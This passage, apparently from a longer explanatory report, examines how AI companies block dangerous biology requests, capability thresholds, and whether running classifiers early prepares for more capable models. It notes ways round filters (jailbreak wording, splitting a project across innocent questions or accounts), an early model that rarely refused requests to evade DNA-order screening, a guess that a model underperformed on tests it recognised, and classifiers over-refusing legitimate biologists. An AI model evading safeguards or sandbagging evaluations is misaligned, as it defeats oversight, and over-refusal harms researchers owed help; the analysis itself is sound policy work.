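# Biological Safeguards on Current AI Models as Preparation for More Capable Ones

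## How AI companies block dangerous biology requests

Biological safeguards are the measures AI companies use to try to keep their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. These are mainly large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions on almost any scientific subject. Much of what they can explain about microbes is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Growing a virus, for example, is a step towards a vaccine and can be a step towards a weapon. Companies cannot easily remove the subject from a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in an issue brief that filtering pathogen research out of the training data can also remove useful biology, and that a model may still gain a dangerous ability by combining harmless material. Some developers filter the data anyway.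 The Forum's member companies also use several layers of safeguards to control what happens when a request comes in.

### The path of one request

Suppose that a doctoral student in a vaccine laboratory asks a model why the virus in her cell cultures is growing poorly.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in two main ways. They show the model example conversations in which it turns down a weapons request and answers a harmless one, and they reward it for answers that human judges prefer. This training changes how the model responds but doesn't remove its underlying knowledge, so a user who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") can sometimes still get the answer, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals. A model or its filters may also turn away legitimate requests, such as a student's question that looks like an attacker's. When this happens as a pattern,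 researchers call it over-refusal.

How a model should respond to a student's question about a virus depends on the virus. The biosecurity group SecureBio has written 542 test prompts, called BioTIER, and sorted them into three tiers: a narrow set of highest-risk topics that it thinks companies should restrict, potentially risky research that verified researchers should have access to, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so the student may get an answer one day and be refused on another.

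The next layer is a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it flags. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced its version in May 2025. It trained the classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then ran them in real time on everything users typed and everything the model wrote. Classifiers of this sort estimate the probability that a text is harmful, and the company chooses the probability at which blocking starts. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests, such as students' questions. These wrongly blocked requests are called false positives. A filter that judges one exchange at a time will also tend to miss attackers who break a harmful project into innocent-looking questions or spread it over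 several accounts.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why companies want both classifiers and models that refuse on their own. Before the model's release in November 2026, SecureBio tested several versions, in part with requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused these requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same condition. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them without the classifiers. This was one benchmark on one type of request, but here the classifiers made up for a weakness in the model's own refusals that OpenAI had not yet fixed.

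When a classifier flags a student's request, some products refuse it, while others use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that flagged questions to Fable 5, then the company's strongest generally available model, would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also conceded that the classifiers' conservative tuning would sometimes catch harmless requests. This design assumes that the older model is less useful to an attacker, but it is also less useful to the student. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

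The classifier is probably the main reason Fable users lose help with legitimate biology. Anthropic loosened the filter in August 2026 but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks and sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), so the student with the ailing virus should expect an answer from that weaker model.

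Besides running live filters, companies monitor accounts over time. Software looks for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as repeated probing for sensitive details, and staff can review the accounts it flags. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). A researcher whose ordinary work resembles a suspicious pattern may lose their account, not just a single answer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies find it hard to define abuse without flagging benign research or intruding on privacy. Its brief also lists a proposed technique that would quietly slow down or degrade answers to suspicious users. A legitimate researcher treated this way might not know it.

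Researchers and institutions can get past some of the filters through vetted access, in which a company loosens its safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes. OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology product that shares its parameters with GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI changed the limit on what the model answers and who may use it, without adding training data or tuning the model further.

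Almost all of these safeguards depend on the model running on the company's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters ("weights"), so users can run it without the developer's classifiers, fallback or account monitoring. The trained refusals remain only until someone retrains the model. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, which is why Anthropic's 2025 measures included more than 100 security controls, among them limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

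### Uplift and marginal risk

The effect of blocking an answer depends on what the person could have done without it. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model to complete a harmful task. Researchers can measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet, and comparing how many in each succeed. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what books, the internet and other tools already allow.

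Anthropic aimed its 2025 safeguards at extended help through a whole weapons project, to the extent that such help goes beyond what people can manage without a language model. It did not design them to hide the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, which anyone can look up and which Anthropic gives as an example of a fact that adds almost nothing. The same distinction applies in biology. An encyclopaedia names the microbe that causes a disease, but a beginner whose experiment has failed for the third time needs someone who can work out from a description what went wrong and what to try next, usually an experienced colleague. Developers therefore test for this kind of help. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists evaluations of general laboratory troubleshooting and of troubleshooting in virology.

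In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs its models' most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI measures a model's uplift, or how much help it gives, against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Measured this way, uplift stays the same however many rival models appear. But a model's marginal risk falls if another developer publishes an equally capable model with no filters, because an attacker gains little from a second one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment and judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

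### Capability thresholds

Developers reserve some layers of safeguards for more capable models. They decide in advance which levels of ability, called capability thresholds, require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class defined by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. The 2025 framework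 commits OpenAI to halting further development at this level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Anthropic began with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added the classifiers, wider monitoring and heavier security described above, with sophisticated non-state attackers in mind. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before determining that the model needed it, to test and refine the protections early.

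Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards, have since adopted two finer levels for chemical and biological weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. CB-1 is thus close to OpenAI's High level, and CB-2 to the first of the two Critical situations.

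The upper threshold, CB-2, has changed at least in its wording. Anthropic's policy used to describe it as help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The 2026 revision requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called the change a clarification. But on a literal reading, a model could meet the old description and not the new one.

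### Where the newest models stand

By early December 2026 neither company had declared a model over its upper biological threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, places the model at CB-1, below CB-2, and Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. In November the company also judged that Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from the expert exercise behind that decision. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people given a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. However, no report has scored above 3 out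 of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 persistently overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

The model saves experts a great deal of time but still has poor judgment, and Anthropic gives the poor judgment more weight. That seems defensible for a threshold about replacing experts. The blogger agrees with the outcome but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. MCNAIR's outside review of the earlier Mythos 5.1 decision had already raised Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive exercises with people. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was from May.

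OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical, and outside evidence on the Critical level is mixed. SecureBio saw no step change in biological capability. Two experts in pandemic science, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, tried a version without safeguards and judged it weak at open-ended thinking about new threats. Sequitur Research, however, found large improvements, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He guesses that the model recognised the tests and underperformed. Nobody has shown this, but if it were true, the reassuring scores would be weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI has begun to prepare for crossing the Critical line and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

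Refusals also make capability harder to measure, because a model that declines a test question may still know the answer. Infobae reports that on one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of questions correctly, just under the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score rose to 85.0%.

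Defenders of strict biological safeguards on current AI models argue that, even if these models could do little harm, companies will need the filters, skills and habits they are building now when a later model gives an attacker serious help. Critics answer that this reasoning burdens researchers now, with no stated limit, to guard against a predicted danger.

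## The case for safeguarding a model before it is dangerous

In May and June 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each explained why they were running biological safeguards on a model they had not found dangerous. Anthropic did not yet know whether its model needed them, while OpenAI had concluded that its model was below the threshold at which its policy required them.

### Two announcements in 2025

Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Claude Opus 4, to be well below its threshold of significant help to would-be weapon-makers with a basic scientific education. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nonetheless improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to put its next most advanced model under the stricter ASL-3 standard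 even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. Anthropic wanted to be able to apply the protections before they became necessary, and it wanted to start early because it expected to keep revising them.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the test tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it under ASL-3 while still working out whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its announcement that releasing it this way let the company develop, test and refine the protections "before we needed them".

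In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on many current models, including the reasoning model o3, which it rated below High. The safeguards included monitors that block suspicious answers, human reviewers, and training that steers the model away from step-by-step instructions on dual-use questions. OpenAI reported that running them had let it significantly improve its technical systems and fix problems in its human review process, though it gave no figures for either. It also rejected waiting to see whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

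### Preparation and precaution

The two companies relied on two arguments that are easily confused. Under the precaution argument, a company safeguards a model because it can't rule out that the model is already dangerous. Under the preparation argument, it safeguards a model because of what it will learn and build for a later one. If a company could prove that its current model gives an attacker no help, only the preparation argument would remain for safeguarding that model. A company that had decided never to build another model would have nothing to prepare for, but it would still have reason to be careful with a model it did not fully understand.

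Anthropic gave both preparation and precaution as reasons for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. The two reasons it settled on after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, being ready and starting to revise early, were about preparation, and it adopted them before it knew how Opus 4 would perform. Once it had the test results, it added the precautionary reason that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Its plans for afterwards fit precaution better, since it said it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. A company interested only in practice would have no reason to remove them, because protecting a harmless model is also practice. A few months later, in its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic justified ASL-3 for the next model only as "a precautionary measure".

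Precaution also explains why Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and not to Claude Sonnet 4, whose improvements in testing were more modest and did not approach the threshold. That difference would matter to a developer worried about present danger, but one that only wanted to learn how classifiers behave could have used either model, perhaps with less disruption if it chose the one with fewer biologists among its users.

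OpenAI's case for o3 is closer to pure preparation, because the company had placed the model below its threshold. But it conceded that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would build a weapon. That uncertainty is some reason to safeguard the model as a precaution.

The precaution and preparation arguments depend on different evidence and call for different safeguards. A careful laboratory trial showing that Opus 4 gave beginners no useful help would undercut the precaution argument for protecting it but not the preparation argument, which would be undercut instead by slow progress in models' biological skills. A company that fears an attack this month needs filters that work now, for every user. A company that is only practising can accept filters that miss some harmful requests, or try them on a fraction of its traffic.

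In practice, a company often can't say which argument it is relying on. In a review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish. For a company in that position, safeguards are both a precaution for a current model whose risk is unclear and preparation for a model it has not yet tested.

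### The premises

Set out in full, the preparation argument has five premises:

1. Serious uplift is coming: a future model will give attackers substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. Safeguards take time to get right.
3. Operating safeguards on a present model shortens that time.
4. What a company learns from a present model carries over to later ones.
5. The cost of running safeguards in the meantime is smaller than the benefit of having them ready.

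People who test the models have forecast serious uplift. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in June 2025 that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. He meant that they could help beginners reproduce threats that experts already know well, and said that models were not yet creating completely new ones (Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*). In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at RAND, an American research organisation, said that models "couldn't really do much" when his team began evaluating them three years earlier. By July 2026 they could use cloud laboratories, which run experiments ordered over the internet, to design and make a range of potentially concerning products with no person involved, and they were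 getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own. These tests don't measure how much a particular attacker would gain, and the forecasts have a mixed record on that.

The easiest premise to accept is that safeguards take time. Heidecke said that neither 99% performance nor even "one in 100,000" would be good enough, and that OpenAI needed something near perfection, with human reviewers quick enough to catch whatever the automated systems missed. Rare failures take a long time to find because a company has to examine many cases before it sees one. Anthropic defined its ASL-3 safeguards in significant detail in its first safety policy, published in September 2023, and activated them in May 2025, 20 months later. It presumably spent some of that time on other things, so the gap is only a rough guide to how long the work takes, but it suggests that a company that starts only when its tests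 come back positive will be late.

Operating safeguards teaches a company some things faster than others. A filter on a popular product screens an enormous number of harmless biology questions, so the company quickly finds out which ones it blocks by mistake and whether its reviewers can keep up. But very few users are trying to build a weapon, so live traffic reveals much less about the attacks that get through. To learn about those, companies pay people to attack the system. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, with the new classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This let the company practise on a model that it had judged not to need them, without blocking ordinary customers.

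A critic could accept that practice helps and still ask why it has to involve real refusals. A company could run a classifier in the background, record what it would have blocked, and let every answer through. It would learn most of what it needs to know about false positives without denying researchers any answers. The best reply is that some lessons require actually blocking requests. Blocked users complain and explain what they were doing, while attackers who meet a working filter try something else. Vetted access is also hard to rehearse without live blocking, since nobody applies for an exemption from a filter that blocks nothing. The need for practice justifies live blocking only to the extent that these lessons matter.

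What a company learns from safeguarding one model is more likely to carry over to the next for some safeguards than for others. A classifier is separate from the model it guards, so a company can put it in front of the next one. Anthropic built its first version by writing a list that sorted uses into prohibited, possibly acceptable but relevant to the threat, and clearly fine, then generating training examples from it. When the threat changes, the company can edit the list and train a new classifier. Its reviewers and vetting procedures also remain in place. Trained refusals carry over less reliably because each new model needs its own training, as the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

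Lessons from safeguarding current models may not apply if the attackers change. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 filters with people of modest expertise in mind, and its ASL-3 security measures were not meant to cover state programmes that specifically target the company. A model that could replace rare specialists would interest better-equipped attackers, and practice against amateurs may not help much against them. Some measures may also be beyond one company. In its 2026 review, Anthropic cited a RAND judgement that security against the most capable institutions is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

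Anthropic reported in the same review that it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That covers Anthropic's own expenses, such as extra computing and staff time, but not the time biologists lose when the safeguards block legitimate questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions until an August 2026 update reduced false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. The case for early safeguards needs to weigh their benefits against these losses as well as the company's expenses.

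### When an early start pays

The comparison fits in one line. Suppose that a company starts running safeguards m months before it otherwise would, at a cost of c for each month. Starting early pays if

c·m < p·g·x

where p is the chance that serious uplift arrives before the safeguards would otherwise have been ready, g is the number of months of exposure that the early start avoids in that case, and x is the expected harm in each exposed month. An exposed month is one in which a dangerous model is available without adequate safeguards. The left side is the price of the early start. The right side is the expected number of exposed months avoided, multiplied by what each of them would have cost.

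As an example with invented numbers, suppose a month of safeguards places a combined burden of one unit on the company and its users (c = 1), and the company starts a year early (m = 12). The total burden is 12 units. Suppose also that there is an even chance that uplift would otherwise arrive before the safeguards (p = 0.5), and that in that case the early start avoids six months of exposure (g = 6). The early start then avoids an expected 0.5 × 6 = 3 months of exposure, so it is worthwhile only if x is above 12 / 3 = 4, meaning that the expected harm of an unprotected month is more than four times the burden of a month of safeguards. If the chance is only one in ten (p = 0.1), the expected exposure avoided falls to 0.6 of a month, and x has to be above 12 / 0.6 = 20.

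The formula includes all the premises. The probability p depends on how soon uplift comes and how long safeguards take. If uplift were certain but ten years away, and a company could build good filters in one year, p would be close to zero. The value of practice and the extent to which it carries over both go into g. If a company learned nothing from early operation, or nothing that helped with the next model, g would be zero, and starting early would not be worthwhile however terrible an attack might be. Starting earlier also has diminishing returns. If the chance stays even and m doubles to 24, but the company learns nothing new in the second year, g is still 6 and x has to be above 8. The formula does not set a largest sensible m, which is the source of the critics' complaint that the argument has no stopping point.

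Defenders of the safeguards cannot settle the question by saying that x is enormous, because x is a probability multiplied by a harm, and both are guesses. If one successful attack would do 100,000 units of harm, to use another invented number, then x is above 4 when the monthly chance of such an attack is more than 1 in 25,000, and above 20 when it is more than 1 in 5,000. Nobody knows the chance of a biological attack that precisely, so two reasonable people could disagree about the safeguards simply because one puts the chance below both figures and the other puts it above both.

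Only the attacks that the safeguards would stop should count, so if an attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model, x should be small even if the attack would be a catastrophe.

The precaution argument adds a term for r, the harm that safeguards on the present model are expected to prevent each month. Starting early is then worthwhile if c·m < p·g·x + r·m. If r is larger than c, the safeguards are worth their cost now, and the company needs no argument about the future. If r is smaller, the harm prevented now offsets part of the cost. In the example with p = 0.5, an r of 0.5 would offset half the cost, and x would have to be above 2 instead of 4. Something like this may be the best way to read the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic did not have to show that the model was dangerous, or that a dangerous one was certain to follow, if the two possibilities together justified the cost.

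### What an early start buys depends on release policy

The inequality assumes that an unprepared company will release the dangerous model anyway. In 2025 both companies had said they would not. In its June statement, OpenAI said it would not release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks, even if that meant delaying the release, limiting who could use the model or turning features off. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force when Opus 4 came out began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

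If a company keeps such a promise but hasn't prepared, it will hold its model back, so there are no exposed months and the public is no less safe than if it had prepared. The benefit of starting early is a faster release. The formula still works if x is replaced by v, the value of having the model one month sooner, so starting early is worthwhile if c·m < p·g·v. With the same invented numbers, v has to be above 4 when p is 0.5, and above 20 when p is 0.1. Some of v is the company's revenue, and some goes to users, including scientists, who get a stronger model sooner in return for putting up with filters on a weaker one. That may be a good trade, but its defenders should call it a scheduling benefit. They can't justify the filters by the attacks they would prevent if the company would never have released the model unfiltered.

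If the company would release the model regardless, early work improves safety directly, and x is the right quantity. So it matters a great deal whether the promise is firm, and Anthropic's has become less firm. Its February 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the revision as abandoning, among other things, the commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports Anthropic's reason as being that, with competitors pressing on, blindly following that principle would not make the world safer.

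In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky defends the change, which he had advocated for. The comments mostly debate whether Anthropic had ever made a promise. One commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Others quote Karnofsky's own earlier description of such policies, under which a company would, if necessary, delay deployment until its safeguards were in place. Karnofsky replies that he had always expected these commitments to work by leading to regulation, and that he had written about "escape clauses" from the start. The first commenter answers that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, which applies if a competitor is less careful.

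The commenter seems right that a promise the company can rewrite is worth less than a firm one. For the preparation argument, though, it is probably more useful to assign a probability h that the company would actually wait than to decide whether its promise was real. Each month saved is then worth h·v + (1 − h)·x. If h is 0.5 and v is 2, which are also invented numbers, the early start in the example with p = 0.5 and g = 6 is worthwhile when x is above 6. The less a company can be trusted to wait, the more of the benefit has to come from x, the harm avoided.

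A firm promise not to sell a dangerous model without safeguards gives a company a commercial reason to build them early. Anthropic says that its original policy worked as an "internal forcing function", and credits it with the increasingly accurate classifiers that it built to comply with ASL-3. Preparation in turn makes the promise easier to keep. If a company has no working filters when its best model is finished, its managers will be tempted to conclude that the model is just under the threshold, or to rewrite the threshold. If the filters are already running, they have much less reason to do either.

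### Planning for when the defences are ready

Noah Smith, an economics writer, made the general case for early action late in 2026 on his blog Noahpinion. Smith thinks a society-wide defence against engineered pathogens will take years to build, so the danger should be judged by how capable AI will be once that defence is working. People who doubt the danger usually point to what AI can do today. In terms of the inequality, Smith is saying that p is high because the defence takes so long. Someone who believes dangerous models are several years off could still accept this argument, as long as the defence takes longer.

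Smith argues that the dangerous models will come soon because experts have repeatedly underestimated AI in their own fields. His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Smith, AI proved it a few weeks later. He admits that AI may progress more slowly in biology because someone has to test its designs in a laboratory, but he answers that existing data may hold much more than people have extracted from it. He also quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who says that a language model has already described to him a kind of biological weapon that he had not realised was possible. Esvelt's report is troubling, but it concerns an idea, and Esvelt writes in the same passage that AI "isn't there yet". The record in mathematics is a reason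 to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress in biology, but it is a weaker reason to expect fast progress, because biological designs still need laboratory testing.

In Noahpinion's *Here's how we're all going to die*, published in August, Smith put the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation at about 10%, and the chance that it causes world-changing destruction at about 30%, "off the top of my head". He gave no period for these odds. If the 10% were spread evenly over 20 years, each month would carry about a 1 in 2,400 chance of the end of civilisation, and almost any early start would pass the test in the previous section, even with a small p. That result depends heavily on an unsupported guess about x. It also doesn't show which safeguards would help. Smith imagines a teenager in 2029 who carries out an attack using a jailbroken Chinese model somewhat behind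 the frontier. No filter on Claude or ChatGPT would stop him, although practice gained on those filters might help if the developer of that model adopted them and they survived the jailbreak.

Smith wants governments to control and monitor machines capable of advanced DNA synthesis, and the United States and the big AI companies to scan orders to biology laboratories worldwide. He also wants sensors for pathogens in air and water, sterilised indoor air, research on making the human body more resistant to new threats, and teams ready to develop vaccines and drugs quickly. None of these six measures requires AI models to refuse biologists' questions. His principle about timing supports early safeguards of many kinds, and someone could accept it fully while thinking that AI companies block too much.

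RAND makes a similar argument with a more detailed plan, a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks that it published in August 2026. "The window for building preventive infrastructure is open now," Nevo said in the announcement, adding that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first (RAND (2026)). The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". So RAND is mainly arguing for preparation. The urgency depends on how long the measures take, and RAND argues that some will take years to build, test and put in place. If governments wait until the risk is undeniable, the protections will lag behind the technology.

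This argument is more convincing for RAND's measures than for a company's filters. Anthropic could train and deploy a classifier without anyone else's agreement. RAND also wants companies, agencies and governments to share warning signs, because an attacker may question several models and order from several suppliers, none of which would see enough to be alarmed. Such a system needs new laws and international agreements, and RAND finds that several of the measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Because so much must be negotiated, the threat is more likely to arrive before this system is ready than before a filter is.

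The measures also differ in their drawbacks. Three of the nine restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and these most resemble the companies' safeguards. Axios pointed out that restricting what is publicly available could slow science down. Guerra proposes tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Another three measures concern early warning of outbreaks, tracing who caused them, and responding quickly. A better outbreak response doesn't withhold information from anyone, and it would be useful against natural diseases even if no AI-enabled attack ever came.

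Smith's conversation with Ramez Naam, a futurist who thinks that civilisation-ending viruses are out of reach even for AI, shows how much a small c matters. By Smith's account, Naam kept that belief, but the two agreed much more once they turned from the danger to the list of defences. Smith's explanation is psychological, that people enjoy thinking about a problem only once there are ideas for solving it. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks p is very small can still favour an early start if c is small too, particularly if the measure has other uses. The same person would want a much higher p before supporting a filter that turns away working biologists every day.

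## What running classifiers early teaches

The preparation argument holds only if running filters on today's models helps a company build better filters for later ones. Anthropic has published a fairly full record for checking this. It includes the method behind its first classifiers, a successor published a year later that needs less compute, and an account of how the company revised Claude Fable 5's biology filter, which blocked far too much at launch.

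### How a company builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content a classifier should allow and block. In its example for chemical weapons, the allowed side includes high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and the blocked side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could not learn that most chemistry is harmless, and the paper considers the allowed side essential for limiting over-refusal.

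Sharma and colleagues then turned the list into training examples by having a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote some in the styles that attackers use, so that the classifier would not depend on particular words. They also added harmless requests from outside contractors. They trained the first classifiers without any harmless examples from real conversations with Claude's users.

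The team trained two classifiers on these examples. One scored the user's request. The other scored the model's answer as it appeared, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that it could stop a dangerous answer halfway. At each token it estimates p, the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the penalty at that token is

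−[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

and training pushes down the sum of these penalties, together with a term that preserves the classifier's ability to predict text. When the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

Testing has to find both misses and false positives. To find misses, the team attacks the system by hand and with automated prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. To find false positives, the team runs the classifiers on ordinary conversations and counts the extra refusals. If either result is poor, it edits the list, generates new examples and trains again. The first prototype went through this cycle before any customer used it, so at least this part of the learning took place without live operation. The prototype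 held up well against attackers but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. The team had fixed much of both problems by the time it published.

### Two generations compared

The published 2025 version of the classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase was about 19 more refusals, which Anthropic reported was not statistically significant.

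*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% additional compute and an 87% drop in refusals.

Most of the compute savings come from checking in two stages. A "probe", a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes, screens all traffic with very little extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide. Because the probe only passes requests on, it can flag harmless ones without blocking them.

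The researchers also changed the training to reduce false alarms. Harmful and harmless answers often begin the same way, and the penalty above pushes the classifier's estimate for such shared openings towards 0.5. The new method weights each position in the text by a factor that grows exponentially with the probe's score there. If two positions score −3 and 3, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. An unremarkable opening therefore has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless text has a large effect. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so one alarming word is unlikely to stop an answer on its own.

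The 87% drop compares figures from two papers that used different classifiers and different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the older design themselves, and it did much better than 0.38%:

| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
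| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for what it flags (final design) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third from the older design to the final one, though two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The saving in computing is much better supported. The final design needs 3.5% of the older design's 23.7% overhead, or about 0.8%, which is close to the 1% that Anthropic gives.

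An overall refusal rate also gives little indication of how often biologists are refused. The researchers set the cut-offs for most of their comparisons on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that presumably contains few from virologists. They noticed that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. As a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of all queries concern laboratory biology and every refusal falls on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that one in ten of those queries is refused.

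Classifiers of this kind clearly improved between 2025 and 2026, but it is harder to show that blocking customers' requests caused the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the new design to further paid attacks on the old one and to the old one's costs and refusals. They also suggest that training data closer to real traffic would help, which is a reason to run classifiers on real conversations, though not necessarily to act on what they flag.

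### The Fable 5 launch and its revision

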